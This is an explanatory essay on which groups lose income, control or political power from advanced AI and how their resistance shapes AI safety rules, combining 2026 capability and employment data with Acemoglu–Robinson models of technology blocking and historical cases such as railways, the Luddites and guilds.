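# Who stands to lose from advanced AI, and how their resistance may shape safety rules

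## What does it mean to lose from advanced AI, and what counts as a safety rule?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that performs tasks which used to require human thought, such as writing, programming, diagnosis and planning. Like earlier technologies, it can make a society richer while making some groups within it poorer or less powerful, and some of those groups have begun to resist it. Professional bodies seek laws that keep a licensed person in charge of certain decisions. Publishers and authors sue AI companies. Towns vote against data centres, the large buildings that house the computers AI runs on, and governments restrict the AI systems that their citizens may use. Much of this resistance takes the form of rules presented as protecting people from harm. Some of the harms are real, and some of the people who ask for the rules would also profit from them, so it is unclear whether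 these groups' resistance will make AI safer or mainly protect their own position.

The strongest AI systems of late 2026 can carry out long pieces of work with little help, above all in programming. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures this ability with a "time horizon". This is the length of task, in the hours a human expert would need, that a model completes about half the time. At the start of 2026 the leading model on this measure, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, had a time horizon of about five hours on software tasks. Its successor reached about twelve hours, with a margin of error from 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, by November the newest models could finish tasks of about a working week, and the horizon was doubling every 3.6 months. METR's *AI R&D-relevant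 model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that capabilities are getting harder to measure.

Most of these gains are on tasks whose results a computer can check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new tests for AI, its staff found none of the designs useful, though the newest models came much closer to METR's standard than those of a year before. Ordinary office work is also messier than benchmark tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with OpenAI's and Google's data on their internal AI use. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

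AI use at work is widespread but mostly light. Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* reports that in August 2026, 53% of US employees used AI in their jobs at least a few times a year and 16% used it daily. Daily use reached 44% in technology and 29% in finance, but no more than 17% in most other industries. The Census Bureau's latest count, reported in Lichtenberg's (2026) *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, found that 25.0% of US workplaces used AI. Older census figures are much lower, partly because the bureau asked only about AI in "producing goods or services" until November 2025, and now asks about any business function. Readers of official documents may also be confused by a change in terms, which Willison (2026) describes in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*. Following a presidential order, the bureau's questionnaire has called AI "Super Intelligence" since October 2026.

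### Losing income, control or power

An economic loser is a group whose income or market shrinks because of a new technology. Illustrators are economic losers if clients who used to pay for drawings now generate them with a chatbot.

There is little evidence so far of such losses on a large scale. Goldman Sachs economists counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. As Lichtenberg notes, the count leaves out hiring freezes and teams that shrink as people leave. It may also include cuts that companies would have made anyway, since AI is a more flattering reason than weak sales. A separate count of AI-attributed cuts, by the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas, peaked at 38,579 announced cuts in May 2026 and fell to 1,265 in October.

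Surveys of employers also show little effect on employment so far. The Census Bureau asked businesses how their use of AI had affected their total employment over the previous six months. Between November 2025 and February 2026, 95.7% reported no change, 2.3% an increase and 2.0% a decrease (Tabarrok 2026, *AI and Employment*). The question would miss a freelance translator whose clients have left, because no firm's headcount falls. In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) got a similar result from nearly 6,000 senior executives in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia. Nine in ten reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. The executives expected AI to cut employment at their firms by 0.7% over the next three years, while employees expected it to raise employment by 0.5%.

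Both surveys predate most of the progress of 2026, so they are weak evidence of what the newest models will do. But they suggest that groups now resisting AI over income are mostly defending income they still have. If employees as a whole do not expect to lose from AI, resistance is more likely to start in occupations where workers see a specific threat and have an organisation to act on it.

People can also lose status or control over their work while their salary stays the same. For example, a bank's loan officer who used to decide on applications may now sign off a program's recommendations and have to explain any disagreement with them. Chueri and Törnberg (2026), in *Meeting the Coming Wave*, a study of parliamentary debate about AI and work, stress that such changes shift economic power well before anyone is unemployed. They mention workers whose tasks an algorithm monitors, professionals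 whose judgement a model displaces, and people whose output employers price against an automated alternative. Job statistics would not show these losses, which probably matter most in professions such as medicine and law, whose members have long governed their own work.

A political loser, by contrast, is a group that holds political power and is more likely to lose it if a new technology spreads. For example, a ruling party might stay in office by handing out clerical jobs in the tax administration. Software that does the clerks' work would save the state money but leave the party with no jobs to hand out. The party might resist the software even though it would make the country richer, along with the party's own leaders as taxpayers. The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson based their account of blocked technologies on political losers, since economic losers without political power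 can object to a technology but seldom stop it.

The three losses can occur separately. For example, a surgeon may earn more with AI but make fewer of the decisions, and a government may preside over an AI boom but fall because of it.

### What a threatened group can do

A group that expects to lose can block the technology, steer it, demand compensation or adapt. Lorry drivers facing driverless lorries, for example, could block them by using political power to stop or delay them, perhaps through a ban on public roads. They could steer the technology by letting it spread but setting terms for who may use it, for what, and under what conditions, such as having a trained driver in every cab. They could demand compensation, such as redundancy pay or a guaranteed income, in return for accepting the vehicles. Or they could adapt by retraining, perhaps to supervise a fleet from a control room.

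These options differ in timing. Blocking and steering happen before the loss, when the drivers can still strike and vote as a large group. Compensation mostly comes afterwards, and the drivers have reason to doubt that the payments will continue once they can no longer apply pressure. Adaptation needs nobody's permission, so people with no union, licence or lobby usually choose it.

Politicians propose some of these options far more often than others. Chueri and Törnberg collected about 1.5 million speeches from 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026, and used a language model, checked against human coders, to find the 5,317 that dealt with AI and work. Of the remedies mentioned in those speeches, 55.2% were promoting and investing in AI, 21.8% were regulation and restriction, and 20.6% were training. Only 2.3% were compensation, even though that category included unemployment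 insurance, shorter working hours and basic income. Regulation and restriction included both blocking (moratoriums and bans) and steering (safeguards and a say for workers), so we can't tell from the 21.8% which of the two politicians prefer.

The low figure for compensation is surprising because earlier research found that workers at risk from automation tend to favour it. Chueri and Törnberg suggest that the people who lose from AI may not yet form stable groups large enough to organise politics around compensation, which fits the employment surveys. However, speeches show what parties offer, and parties do not always speak for the losers among their voters. Workers exposed to automation are more likely than others to support the radical right, yet radical-right speakers presented AI as an opportunity about as often as mainstream conservatives did. The radical left was the only party family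 whose main response was restriction.

Some people outside parliaments also call for compensation. In *The Coming AI Backlash*, an essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, McGuire advocates income support and help changing jobs, and warns that without them public anger will overwhelm any permissive policy towards AI. The forecast is about the United States, where polling cited by McGuire found that 46% of voters viewed AI negatively and 26% positively. If the forecast is right, failing to compensate people who lose from AI would push them towards blocking it.

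### Safety rules and their targets

A safety rule is any rule that its backers justify as a way to prevent harm from AI, whatever its actual effect. The definition is deliberately broad. US state lawmakers introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025, and McGuire describes a range from simple disclosure requirements through compulsory safety testing to moratoriums on new data centres. These measures have little in common except that they concern AI, and the clearest way to sort them is by what they regulate.

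Frontier safety rules govern the development of the most capable models, for example by requiring testing or incident reports. They apply to the few companies that can afford to build such models, and they aim to prevent severe harms. McGuire describes models that find security holes in software better than the best human specialists and can guide an untrained person through engineering a dangerous virus. For translators and accountants whose jobs are threatened, these rules can at most delay the threat, because a model can pass every test for dangerous capabilities and still do their work.

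Other rules govern how AI is used in a particular job or product, regardless of which model it uses. A common form is the human-decision requirement, under which a person, often a licensed one, must make or approve a decision that AI could make. For instance, Green and left-wing members of European parliaments have pressed for human oversight of automated decisions in the workplace. With such rules, safety and employment are hard to separate, because the person who does the checking may be the person whose job was at risk.

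The remaining rules apply to the building of data centres. In July 2026 New York became the first US state to freeze new ones. The order pauses environmental permits (Law360, *NY Gov. Signs Data Center Moratorium Executive Order*) for data centres that draw 50 megawatts or more (Stanciuc, 2026, *New York freezes new data centres for a year*). Its stated purpose is to protect the environment and the energy grid (ABC News, 2026, *New York to impose the country's first statewide moratorium on data centers*). Neither aim concerns what an AI model does once it is running. The freeze does not affect existing models, and a developer can build in another state.

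However, a rule's target can differ from its purpose. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have called for a national moratorium on data centres until strong AI regulations are in place. Their proposal targets buildings, but its purpose is to win rules on models and workplaces.

### Judging a rule by its effects

A safety rule may reduce harm, protect incumbents, do both or do neither. Incumbents are the people and organisations that already hold the income, market or power at stake. They can include large AI companies, which a rule protects if it is so expensive to follow that smaller rivals give up. A rule reduces harm only if less harm happens with it than without it, counting the harm done by the old way of working. For example, a rule that keeps safe self-driving vehicles off the road does not reduce harm if tired people drive instead.

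Four invented rules show the possible outcomes:

- **It reduces harm and protects no incumbent.** A law makes every developer of a highly capable model report any case in which the model broke into an outside computer system. The regulator passes the details to all developers, large and small, who fix the same weakness. Reporting costs little, and nobody gains a market from it.
- **It protects incumbents and does not reduce harm.** A state requires a licensed surveyor to countersign every boundary map that AI draws. The land registry already catches the errors with an automatic check, so the surveyors sign unread and collect a fee.
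- **It does both.** A pharmacist must approve any change that AI makes to the prescriptions of patients on five or more medicines. Pharmacists catch dangerous combinations that the model misses, and they also keep work that hospitals had planned to cut.
- **It does neither.** A state forbids medical chatbots to use the word "doctor". The companies rename them, patients get the same advice as before, and clinics lose just as many visits.

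The motives of a rule's backers do not determine its effects. The pharmacists' rule would prevent the same number of poisonings even if their association had lobbied purely for its members' salaries. A legislator's sincere fear of wrong maps would not by itself make the surveyors' rule prevent them. Motives are still worth knowing, because a group that wants the fee more than the safety will probably resist any cheaper check that works as well. Scholars of regulation call it capture when a group bends a rule towards its own interest and away from its stated purpose. Showing capture takes evidence of the rule's effects as well as of who lobbied for it.

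The right classification can also change while the text of the rule stays the same. Suppose a later model misses fewer dangerous combinations than the pharmacists do, and their review no longer catches anything. The rule that once saved patients would then only delay their medicine and protect the pharmacists' jobs. At AI's 2026 rate of improvement, that could happen within a few years after a law passes, and the profession that benefits would have little reason to point it out.

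## Why would a powerful group block a technology that makes society richer?

Rulers have sometimes refused technologies that would have made them richer, as some nineteenth-century emperors and landed elites did with railways. This is puzzling because a group strong enough to stop a technology seems better off letting it in and taking a share of the extra wealth. For example, a ruling party that hands out clerical jobs in the tax administration could install software that replaces the clerks, then spend the savings on its supporters.

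Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Political Losers as a Barrier to Economic Development*, argue against the usual explanation, which is that groups block technologies to protect their incomes. They point out that economic losers have rarely stopped a major technology. The Luddites, English weavers who smashed the machines that were putting them out of work, failed. The usual explanation also assumes that the losers have enough power to block a technology, but they could instead use that power to tax whoever gains.

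Acemoglu and Robinson argue that a powerful group may block such a technology because it threatens the group's power. A group that is sure to keep its power has little reason to block the technology, since it can tax the gains later. So among the groups strong enough to block it, the ones with a reason to do so are those that stand to lose political power.

### Why a promise of compensation fails

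Suppose the citizens who would benefit from the tax software offer the ruling party's members a pension for life if the party accepts it. Both sides would gain. According to the Coase theorem in economics, people who can bargain freely and make binding agreements will reach a deal like this, and the beneficial change will go ahead.

The agreement is hard to make binding. Once the party has lost office, a new government can cancel the pensions, and the party will have no jobs left to hand out and no other way to punish that government. The party expects this, so it refuses. This is the commitment problem, in which winners cannot credibly promise to compensate losers who will have no power to enforce the promise.

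The same problem affects economic losers, as Acemoglu, Simon Johnson and Robinson (2005) explain in a handbook chapter. Mill owners could have promised the weavers high wages for life in return for leaving the machines alone. But once the machines were running, the owners would have saved money by firing the weavers and hiring cheaper, unskilled workers. If the owners had paid in advance instead, the weavers could have taken the money and broken the machines anyway.

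Writing the promise into law helps only while somebody can enforce it. The handbook chapter gives the example of Zimbabwe, whose constitution guaranteed the white minority representation in parliament. Robert Mugabe's government removed that guarantee in 1987, at the first opportunity, and amended the constitution in 1990 to allow land redistribution. This case did not involve a new technology, but a displaced profession that relied on a legal guarantee of income could also lose it to a later government.

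There is some experimental evidence that commitment matters. In *The Political Coase Theorem*, Galiani, Torrens and Yanguas (2014) had people bargain in a laboratory and varied how far they could commit to their promises. Groups with more ability to commit reached better joint outcomes, even when they had to redistribute political power to do so. However, only large improvements in commitment had a significant effect. People also cooperated more than the theory predicted when commitment was weak, and less when it was strong. The commitment problem therefore seems real but less absolute than in the theory, and a slightly firmer promise of compensation probably won't win over a threatened group.

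A threatened profession may prefer a law requiring human decisions to a promise of income support, partly because the law preserves some of its bargaining power. For example, pharmacists can withhold their approval as long as the law requires it, but they would have nothing to withhold if they lived on promised payments.

### The incumbent's calculation

Acemoglu and Robinson put the argument into a small model. One firm has a monopoly on a manufactured good and also controls the government. A rival has a better way to make the good. The incumbent first decides whether to pay to block the rival. Chance then determines whether the incumbent keeps power, and if it does, it sets taxes. Everything is priced in corn, the other good in this economy. The symbols are:

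- **q** is the incumbent's chance of keeping power if it blocks.
- **s** is its chance of keeping power if it lets the technology in. The model assumes that s is never higher than q.
- **T** is the rent from power, here a fixed tax that whoever holds power can collect from citizens.
- **p₀** and **p₁** are the productivity of the old and new technologies, meaning the units of the manufactured good that each makes from one unit of corn.
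- **a** is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how demand responds to price. Consumers buy a quantity equal to the price raised to the power −1/(1 − a), so at a = 1/2, doubling the price cuts sales to a quarter.
- **C** is the cost of blocking.

The incumbent's monopoly profit with the old technology is M = (1 − a)(a·p₀)^(a/(1−a)). The most it can collect by taxing the rival's sales is G = (1 − a)(a²·p₁)^(a/(1−a)). It collects this amount at a tax rate of 1 − a, because a higher rate would shrink sales enough to lower revenue.

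An incumbent that blocks always keeps its monopoly profit M, and it also gets T if it stays in power. Its expected payoff is qT + M − C. An incumbent that lets the technology in gets T + G if it stays in power and nothing if it falls, so its expected payoff is s(T + G). It blocks if the first payoff is larger, which means:

(q − s)T + M − sG > C

Written out in full, the condition is:

(q − s)T + (1 − a)(a·p₀)^(a/(1−a)) − s(1 − a)(a²·p₁)^(a/(1−a)) > C

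An incumbent group has two reasons to block a technology. It expects to lose rent because the technology weakens its hold on power, and it would give up profit by letting a rival in. The tax it can expect to collect from the rival counts against blocking.

For example, let a = 1/2, p₀ = 1, p₁ = 4, T = 1 and C = 0.1, so the new technology is four times as productive as the old. Keeping the monopoly then pays M = 0.25, while taxing the rival pays G = 0.5. Society's total benefit from the good, counting consumers, producers and tax revenue, also rises from 0.75 to 1.75.

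A completely secure incumbent has q = s = 1. The left side of the condition is then 0 + 0.25 − 0.5 = −0.25, so the incumbent lets the technology in and would do so even if blocking were free.

Now suppose the incumbent has a 90% chance of keeping power if it blocks and a 40% chance if it doesn't (q = 0.9, s = 0.4). The left side becomes 0.5 + 0.25 − 0.2 = 0.55, well above the cost of 0.1, so it blocks. The technology and its benefits are the same as before. A better technology could still persuade the incumbent not to block, because there would be more to tax, but p₁ would have to exceed 13, more than three times the productivity that was enough for the secure incumbent.

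If the incumbent is certain to fall once the technology arrives (s = 0), the third term disappears and the left side is 0.9 + 0.25 = 1.15, however productive the technology is. The incumbent would receive none of the gain, so no gain is large enough to win its consent.

Incumbents are generally more likely to block a technology when it threatens their power more, when that power is worth more to them, when their existing profits are higher, and when there would be less to tax after the technology is adopted.

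### When a purely economic loser blocks

The formula also covers some groups whose political power is not at risk. If a group can block a technology but cannot tax it, G is zero. A medical licensing board, for instance, may be able to keep a diagnostic program out of clinics, but it cannot tax the company that sells it. With the other numbers from the example, even a perfectly secure group then scores 0.25 and blocks the technology.

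A group that expects to lose power soon, with or without the technology, may also block it. With q = s = 0.2, the technology makes no difference to the group's power, but the left side is 0.25 − 0.1 = 0.15, which is still above the cost. In the model, a ban outlives the ruler who imposed it, so a ruler who expects to lose power can still use one to protect its business.

Acemoglu and Robinson consider limits on what a group can tax, but find it plausible that any group strong enough to block a technology could later lobby successfully for a share of the gains. This is convincing for a government or a ruling class, but less so for a professional body, whose power may consist of a veto over one kind of work. For these bodies, I expect the ability to share in the gains to matter at least as much as the security of their power, so the claim that political losers do the blocking is too narrow.

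### Why both security and competition favour adoption

The first model takes the chances of keeping power as given. Acemoglu and Robinson (2006) went on to model what determines them in *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective*. The central idea is the political replacement effect, the fall in a ruler's chance of staying in power that a new technology causes. Acemoglu and Robinson (2002) explain in the working-paper version that the name adapts an idea of the economist Kenneth Arrow. Arrow argued that a monopolist gains less from an invention than a newcomer does, because the monopolist's new profits partly replace its old ones.

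They suggest three ways in which a technology could weaken a ruler:

- It may enrich a rival group, which then spends its new wealth on contesting power.
- It may move the threats. A ruler with ten garrisons and two rebellious provinces can put five garrisons in each. If a new technology could stir up revolt in any of ten provinces, the ruler has to spread the garrisons thinly, and a revolt is more likely to succeed.
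- It may make the ruler's skills obsolete. Rulers hold power partly because they suit existing conditions, and they may not suit the new ones.

In the model, a ruler decides in each period whether to adopt a technology that multiplies output by g, at no cost. Citizens then learn the cost of replacing the ruler and decide whether to do so. Any new ruler adopts the technology. The ruler's incumbency advantage is µ, which is low where political competition is strong. The erosion factor γ measures how much of that advantage the technology destroys, and γ = 1 means it destroys none.

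A ruler who adopts survives with probability ½ + µ. A ruler who blocks survives with probability ½ + γµ − (g − 1). The old order gives the blocking ruler more protection, which is why µ is multiplied by γ. But citizens know that a new ruler would bring the extra output, so the size of that gain, g − 1, counts against the ruler who refuses it. Both probabilities stay between 0 and 1. Since adoption also raises the output that the ruler can tax, the ruler adopts if:

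g × (½ + µ) ≥ ½ + γµ − (g − 1)

Suppose the technology raises output by 5% (g = 1.05) and the erosion factor is 1.5. Three rulers who differ only in their incumbency advantage then choose as follows:

| Incumbency advantage (µ) | Chance of survival if the ruler adopts | Value of adopting | Value of blocking | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.525 | 0.45 | Adopts |
| 0.2 | 70% | 0.735 | 0.75 | Blocks |
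| 0.5 | 100% | 1.05 | 1 | Adopts |

The first ruler has no advantage to protect, and blocking the technology would only give citizens another reason to choose somebody else. The second blocks it because they have an advantage worth protecting but cannot count on keeping it. The third will survive either way, so they adopt it for the extra revenue. With these numbers, rulers block when µ is between about 0.17 and 0.45, which corresponds to a chance of surviving adoption between about 67% and 95%, so even a fairly secure ruler can block.

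The result depends on the size of the gain. If the technology raised output by 6% instead of 5%, the second ruler would adopt it, because adopting would be worth 0.742 and blocking 0.74. In this basic version, a ruler who adopts always has at least an even chance of survival, so a ruler would always accept a technology that doubled output. In the earlier model, a ruler certain to fall refused the technology however large the gain. AI's economic gains could be very large, and they may persuade groups that have a fair chance of keeping their position, but they won't persuade a group that is certain it will lose it.

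Security is also hard to measure before a ruler has acted. The Ottoman Empire and imperial China look like counterexamples, since their rulers seem to have been highly entrenched but often blocked change. Acemoglu and Robinson reply that these rulers were less secure than they looked, and that rivals deposed and beheaded many sultans. The reply is plausible, but if blocking change is itself taken as proof of insecurity, no case could disprove the theory. To make a useful forecast about AI, a forecaster has to judge a group's security from other evidence, such as elections, coups or membership figures, before looking at whether the group resists.

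### Rents from power and pressure from rivals

Rulers often have income that does not grow with the technology, such as rents from land or natural resources. Acemoglu and Robinson show that this income makes rulers more likely to block the technology, because they would lose all of it if they lost power and adopting the technology would not increase it.

The ruler with µ = 0.2 from the earlier example would adopt a technology that raises output by 8% if taxes were the only income, since adopting yields 0.756 and blocking yields 0.72. But if the ruler also collects rents from land and values each period's income at 90% of the previous period's, the ruler blocks when the rents are more than about twice the tax revenue. Such blocking can end without a radical change in policy, because rulers sometimes fall, their successors adopt new technologies, and output grows until the old rents are small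 relative to tax revenue.

Unlike rents, an educated workforce makes rulers less likely to block a new technology, because it makes the technology more productive and so increases the tax they can collect from it. However, education can also help people organise against a ruler, so the same fear of being replaced may lead rulers to neglect schools.

A foreign threat also makes blocking less attractive. In the model, a country that falls behind is easier to invade, and a ruler who loses a war loses everything. The second ruler, who blocked the 5% technology, would adopt it if the country had an 80% chance of avoiding conquest without it and an 84% chance with it. Adopting would then be worth 0.735 × 0.84 = 0.617, and blocking would be worth 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6. The ruler would still be slightly less likely to survive overall by adopting, at 59% against 60%. But that gap is smaller than the gap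 without the foreign threat, which was 70% against 75%, and the extra revenue is now enough to outweigh it.

### Five questions to ask about any threatened group

The two models suggest five questions for predicting whether a government, industry or profession will try to block AI:

1. **Can it block now?** Both models start with an incumbent that can. Many groups threatened by AI cannot, or can do so only locally. A town can refuse a data centre, but it can't stop its residents from using a model that runs elsewhere.
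2. **Does the technology erode its power?** The relevant comparison is between the group's prospects with the technology and without it. A group that is declining anyway has less power to protect, although it may still want to leave a ban behind.
3. **Can it share the gains?** A government can tax AI companies, and a hospital can keep the money it saves. A group whose only power is a veto may have no way to collect, and the commitment problem gives it reason to distrust promises.
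4. **What does blocking cost?** The cost includes lobbying and enforcement, and also the anger of people who wanted the technology. Where political competition is strong, that anger can cost a government its office.
5. **Is a rival pressing?** The models consider military rivals, but a competing firm or a neighbouring state that adopts AI could put similar pressure on a group to give way.

We have to consider these answers together. For example, a government may fear that AI will weaken its hold on power and still adopt it, because it can tax the gains and a hostile neighbour is adopting it too. A profession that AI threatens less may block it, because it cannot tax the gains and has no such rival.

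### Where the models fit AI poorly

In these models, a ruler can only block or allow a technology, whereas much of the resistance to AI consists of attempts to steer it. A ruler might permit AI only through companies it controls, collecting the gains while limiting its loss of power. The models also assume that a new technology never strengthens the incumbent ruler. AI could do so, for example by making surveillance cheaper, and a ruler who expected that would have a strong reason to adopt it. Finally, the models include only a single ruler, while AI rules often come from alliances. Acemoglu and Robinson conclude that their account needs a theory of how groups form coalitions.

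The model's most serious limitation is its assumption that the new technology always benefits society. Acemoglu and Robinson prove that a planner who wanted to maximise output would always adopt it, because output rises and citizens can replace a bad ruler more easily. All blocking in the model is therefore wasteful, but since this follows from the assumptions, it is not evidence that blocking AI would be wasteful.

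In more recent work, Acemoglu no longer assumes that new technology always makes society richer. Acemoglu (2025), in *Nobel Lecture*, compares AI with colonialism and industrialisation, other periods of disruption when institutions shaped who gained and who lost. Societies can choose between different kinds of technology, and some choices favour the rich at the expense of the poor. Too much automation could lower productivity if machines take over tasks that people do better. In that case, resistance that redirected AI towards more useful work could make society richer.

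Neither model includes the risk of an accident or misuse. In the first worked example, the new technology adds 1 to the total benefit from the good. If it also carried a 2% chance of a disaster that would do 60 in harm, the expected harm would be 1.2, and society would be better off without it. Other economists have built models in which, for similar reasons, it is optimal to adopt a dangerous technology more slowly. But the risk would change the incumbent's calculation only if the disaster would harm the incumbent too. Otherwise, a secure incumbent would still let the technology in and tax it, and a threatened one would still block it, which in this case would protect everyone else.

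## Does history bear the framework out?

If threatened power explains blocking better than lost income does, groups facing the same economic loss should have behaved differently depending on how secure their power was. Acemoglu and Robinson look for this pattern among the landowners who governed most of Europe when industry arrived. Landowners everywhere stood to lose money because growing cities drew workers off the land, which tended to raise wages and lower rents. They mostly let industry grow in Britain and Germany but resisted it in Russia and Austria-Hungary.

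### Landed elites and the railway

The gap was plain in railways, a key technology of the Industrial Revolution. In 1850 the lengths of track were:

| Country | Railway track in 1850 (km) |
|---|---|
| United States | 14,518 |
| Britain | 9,797 |
| Germany | 5,856 |
| Habsburg Empire (Austria-Hungary) | 1,357 |
| Russian Empire | 501 |

Russia was by far the largest of the five but also poor, so the figures alone don't prove that anybody blocked anything. The rulers' own words are better evidence. Emperor Francis I of Austria refused to approve a steam railway "lest revolution might come into the country", and the first steam line came only after his death in 1835. The finance minister of Tsar Nicholas I turned down railway proposals because they encouraged "frequent and useless travel". Acemoglu and Robinson collect these remarks, along with historians' accounts that the Russian state expected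 factories to gather discontented workers in cities and railways to carry them around, and none of these objections concerned landowners' incomes.

Acemoglu and Robinson explain the difference by how secure the elites were and how much they had at stake. In Britain, the House of Lords protected landed interests until after 1906, the vote spread slowly through reforms in 1832, 1867 and 1884, and many aristocrats had money in trade as well as land. In Prussia, the largest German state, the landowners known as Junkers allied with industrialists in the coalition of "iron and rye" and won protection for their crops after the 1870s. Russian and Austrian landowners drew large rents from feudal labour and could lose those rents along with their power, and their monarchies had little support outside the elite. American politicians were insecure too, but they competed for the votes of a wide electorate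 that wanted growth, and subsidised railways.

Germany fits this account badly. The alliance that supposedly made the Junkers secure came after the revolution of 1848, yet by 1850 Germany had more than four times as much railway track as the Habsburg Empire. Acemoglu and Robinson concede that before 1848 many Junkers opposed industry and the Prussian state distrusted railways. They also note that Germany felt the revolutions of 1848 as intensely as Austria-Hungary did. An observer in 1845 would have had little reason to think the Prussian elite was more secure than the Habsburg elite.

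The British case raises a different difficulty, because the landowners eventually lost power. Acemoglu and Robinson reply that gradual concessions kept the aristocracy in control for about a century. That is plausible, and it means an elite may accept a technology that eventually displaces it if the displacement is slow or hard to foresee.

Countries can also fall behind without anyone blocking new technology. The economic historian Carl Benedikt Frey argues in *How Progress Ends* (2025) that decentralised societies are good at exploring new technologies but that scaling them up takes bureaucracy, so a country whose institutions don't adapt will stagnate. Such differences could explain some of Russia's shortfall in railway track. Acemoglu and Robinson call their own explanation of the national differences speculative.

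### What changed after the Crimean War

A change of policy within one country is better evidence than a comparison between countries, because most other things stay the same. Russia lost the Crimean War of 1853–56 to an alliance that included Britain and France, and the defeat exposed how far it had fallen behind. Nicholas's successor, Alexander II, then began building railways on a large scale, freed the serfs and introduced a western legal system. Rapid industrialisation followed. The landowners' feudal rents had been just as large before the war, so the foreign threat was what had changed.

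This is an imperfect test, because Nicholas died in 1855 and Russia got a new ruler at almost the same time as a new reason to modernise. But the tsars' old fears proved well founded. According to Acemoglu and Robinson, industry created a small urban working class, which went on strike in 1902 and 1903 and helped to bring about the revolution of 1905. The tsars had understood the risk that railways posed, and the war changed how they weighed it against the risk of not modernising.

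Japan reacted to a foreign threat without fighting a war. Its rulers, the Tokugawa shoguns, had banned almost all overseas trade, partly because it could have strengthened rival lords. After an American fleet arrived in Tokyo Bay in 1853, the Japanese elite turned to industry, steering the change rather than blocking it. The new government that took over in 1868 went further. It broke the power of the regional lords, left much of industry to a few wealthy families with close ties to the state, and adopted a constitution on the Prussian model that looked representative but kept the oligarchy in control.

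The turning point in Austria-Hungary was the revolution of 1848. The government had kept railways scarce, but revolution came anyway, and afterward it freed its peasants and promoted industry. The Austrian case therefore supports the claim that rulers blocked railways out of fear, but it gives little reason to think the blocking worked.

### Weavers, guilds and the governments that backed them

The Luddites, Acemoglu and Robinson's main example of economic losers without power, attacked machinery in the English Midlands and North, and their attacks peaked in 1811–12 (World Economic Forum, 2014). Their complaint was reasonable. Frey and Rahbari's *Automation and its enemies* points out that wages stagnated or fell for some workers during early industrialisation while industrialists' rate of profit doubled. Workers petitioned Parliament to keep machines out, but Parliament ignored them. The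 government sent 12,000 troops against the Luddites, more than Wellington had taken to the Peninsular War in 1808, and the conflict was over within six years.

The Luddites were unusual mainly in how completely they lost. Guilds, associations of people in the same trade, resisted new technology much more successfully. An article for VoxEU contrasts the Luddites' brief revolt with the many craft guilds that kept new technology from spreading for much of the medieval period. Guild members were economic losers, since a labour-saving machine would have cut the value of their skill, yet they won barriers that lasted for generations.

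They did so by working with the authorities. Ogilvie (2014), in *The Economics of Guilds*, argues that guilds and political elites together extracted profits that neither could have extracted alone. Some scholars instead see guilds as a way to train apprentices and guarantee quality. For a later book, Ogilvie tested both views against a database of more than 17,000 observations, according to the Cambridge Faculty of Economics. Even if guilds did some good, their history shows that people who don't run the state can block a technology when those who do run it share in the profits.

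Fear of unrest also gave rulers a reason to help. In his history of automation, which the Brussels think tank FEPS reviewed, Frey describes governments that usually sided with labour and banned machines because of this fear. In the seventeenth century, for example, many European cities banned automatic looms. Frey and Rahbari call resistance to job-threatening technology the historical norm and say that British governments were the first to side with inventors. Frey attributes the change to the growing influence of Britain's commercial class, which profited from machines, and to rivalry with other states, which made falling behind riskier.

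This account blurs the line between economic and political losers. A ruler may ban a loom to protect his power because weavers would riot to protect their income. Acemoglu and Robinson underrate how often economic losers can get a ruler to act for them, either by sharing profits with him or by frightening him. The Luddites could do neither, because the British government had little to gain from them and enough soldiers to suppress them.

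Competition between places weakened the guilds' power. Desmet, Greif and Parente (2018), in *Spatial Competition, Innovation and Institutions*, argue that once craft guilds are taken into account, industrialisation depends on competition between the guilds' jurisdictions rather than on the size of the market. Suppose the weavers of one town keep out a loom that halves the cost of cloth. If the next town allows it, the first town's weavers lose their customers anyway and gain nothing from the ban. Desmet and colleagues use this to explain why Europe industrialised before China, where local workers were still smashing imported sewing machines in the late nineteenth century.

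### A test across two centuries

A few cases can support almost any theory, since a historian who already knows which countries industrialised can usually find a reason why they did. Comin and Hobijn (2005), in *Lobbies and Technology Diffusion*, therefore ran a statistical test on 20 technologies in 23 countries between 1788 and 2001. No record of lobbying covers that whole period, so they identified where lobbying should matter and looked for its effects there.

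In their model, the makers of an old technology pay a legislator to regulate a new one before it arrives. The legislator will agree only if the payment covers the cost of getting the rule past courts and other institutions, plus the risk of losing office over it. The smallest acceptable payment is 2b(1 − β) + S, where b is what a period in office is worth to the legislator, β captures the chance of staying in office after passing the rule, and S is the cost of getting the rule through. The first term is doubled because two more periods follow.

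Suppose b is 10 and S is 3. In a democracy where the rule cuts the legislator's chance of survival to 70%, the price is 6 + 3 = 9. A dictator whose position doesn't depend on the rule would accept 3. An industry that expects to earn 5 from the delay will therefore buy protection from the dictator but not from the democratic legislator.

Even when legislators are willing, regulation can raise the cost of a new technology only so far. In the model, when α = ½ (α governs how fast the returns to extra equipment diminish), a rule that quadruples the cost of new equipment stops a technology that is 50% more productive than the old one. The same rule fails against a technology more than twice as productive, because buyers choose it anyway, so the old industry has no reason to pay for the rule. New technologies also get cheaper with time, so even successful lobbying only delays them. Lobbying therefore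 matters when the new technology is not far better than the old one and legislators are cheap to persuade.

Comin and Hobijn separate the effect of lobbying from other differences between countries by comparing technologies that had a close rival with technologies that did not. Suppose democracies adopt telephones faster than dictatorships do. They may be richer or better educated, but that would also help them adopt the telegraph. The telephone was only about three times as fast as the telegraph for typical tasks, and it competed with telegraph companies that had networks to protect. The telegraph had no close rival because it cut the time to send a page from New York to Chicago from ten days to five minutes. If democracy speeds up adoption of the telephone more than adoption of the telegraph, Comin and Hobijn attribute the extra effect to weaker lobbying.

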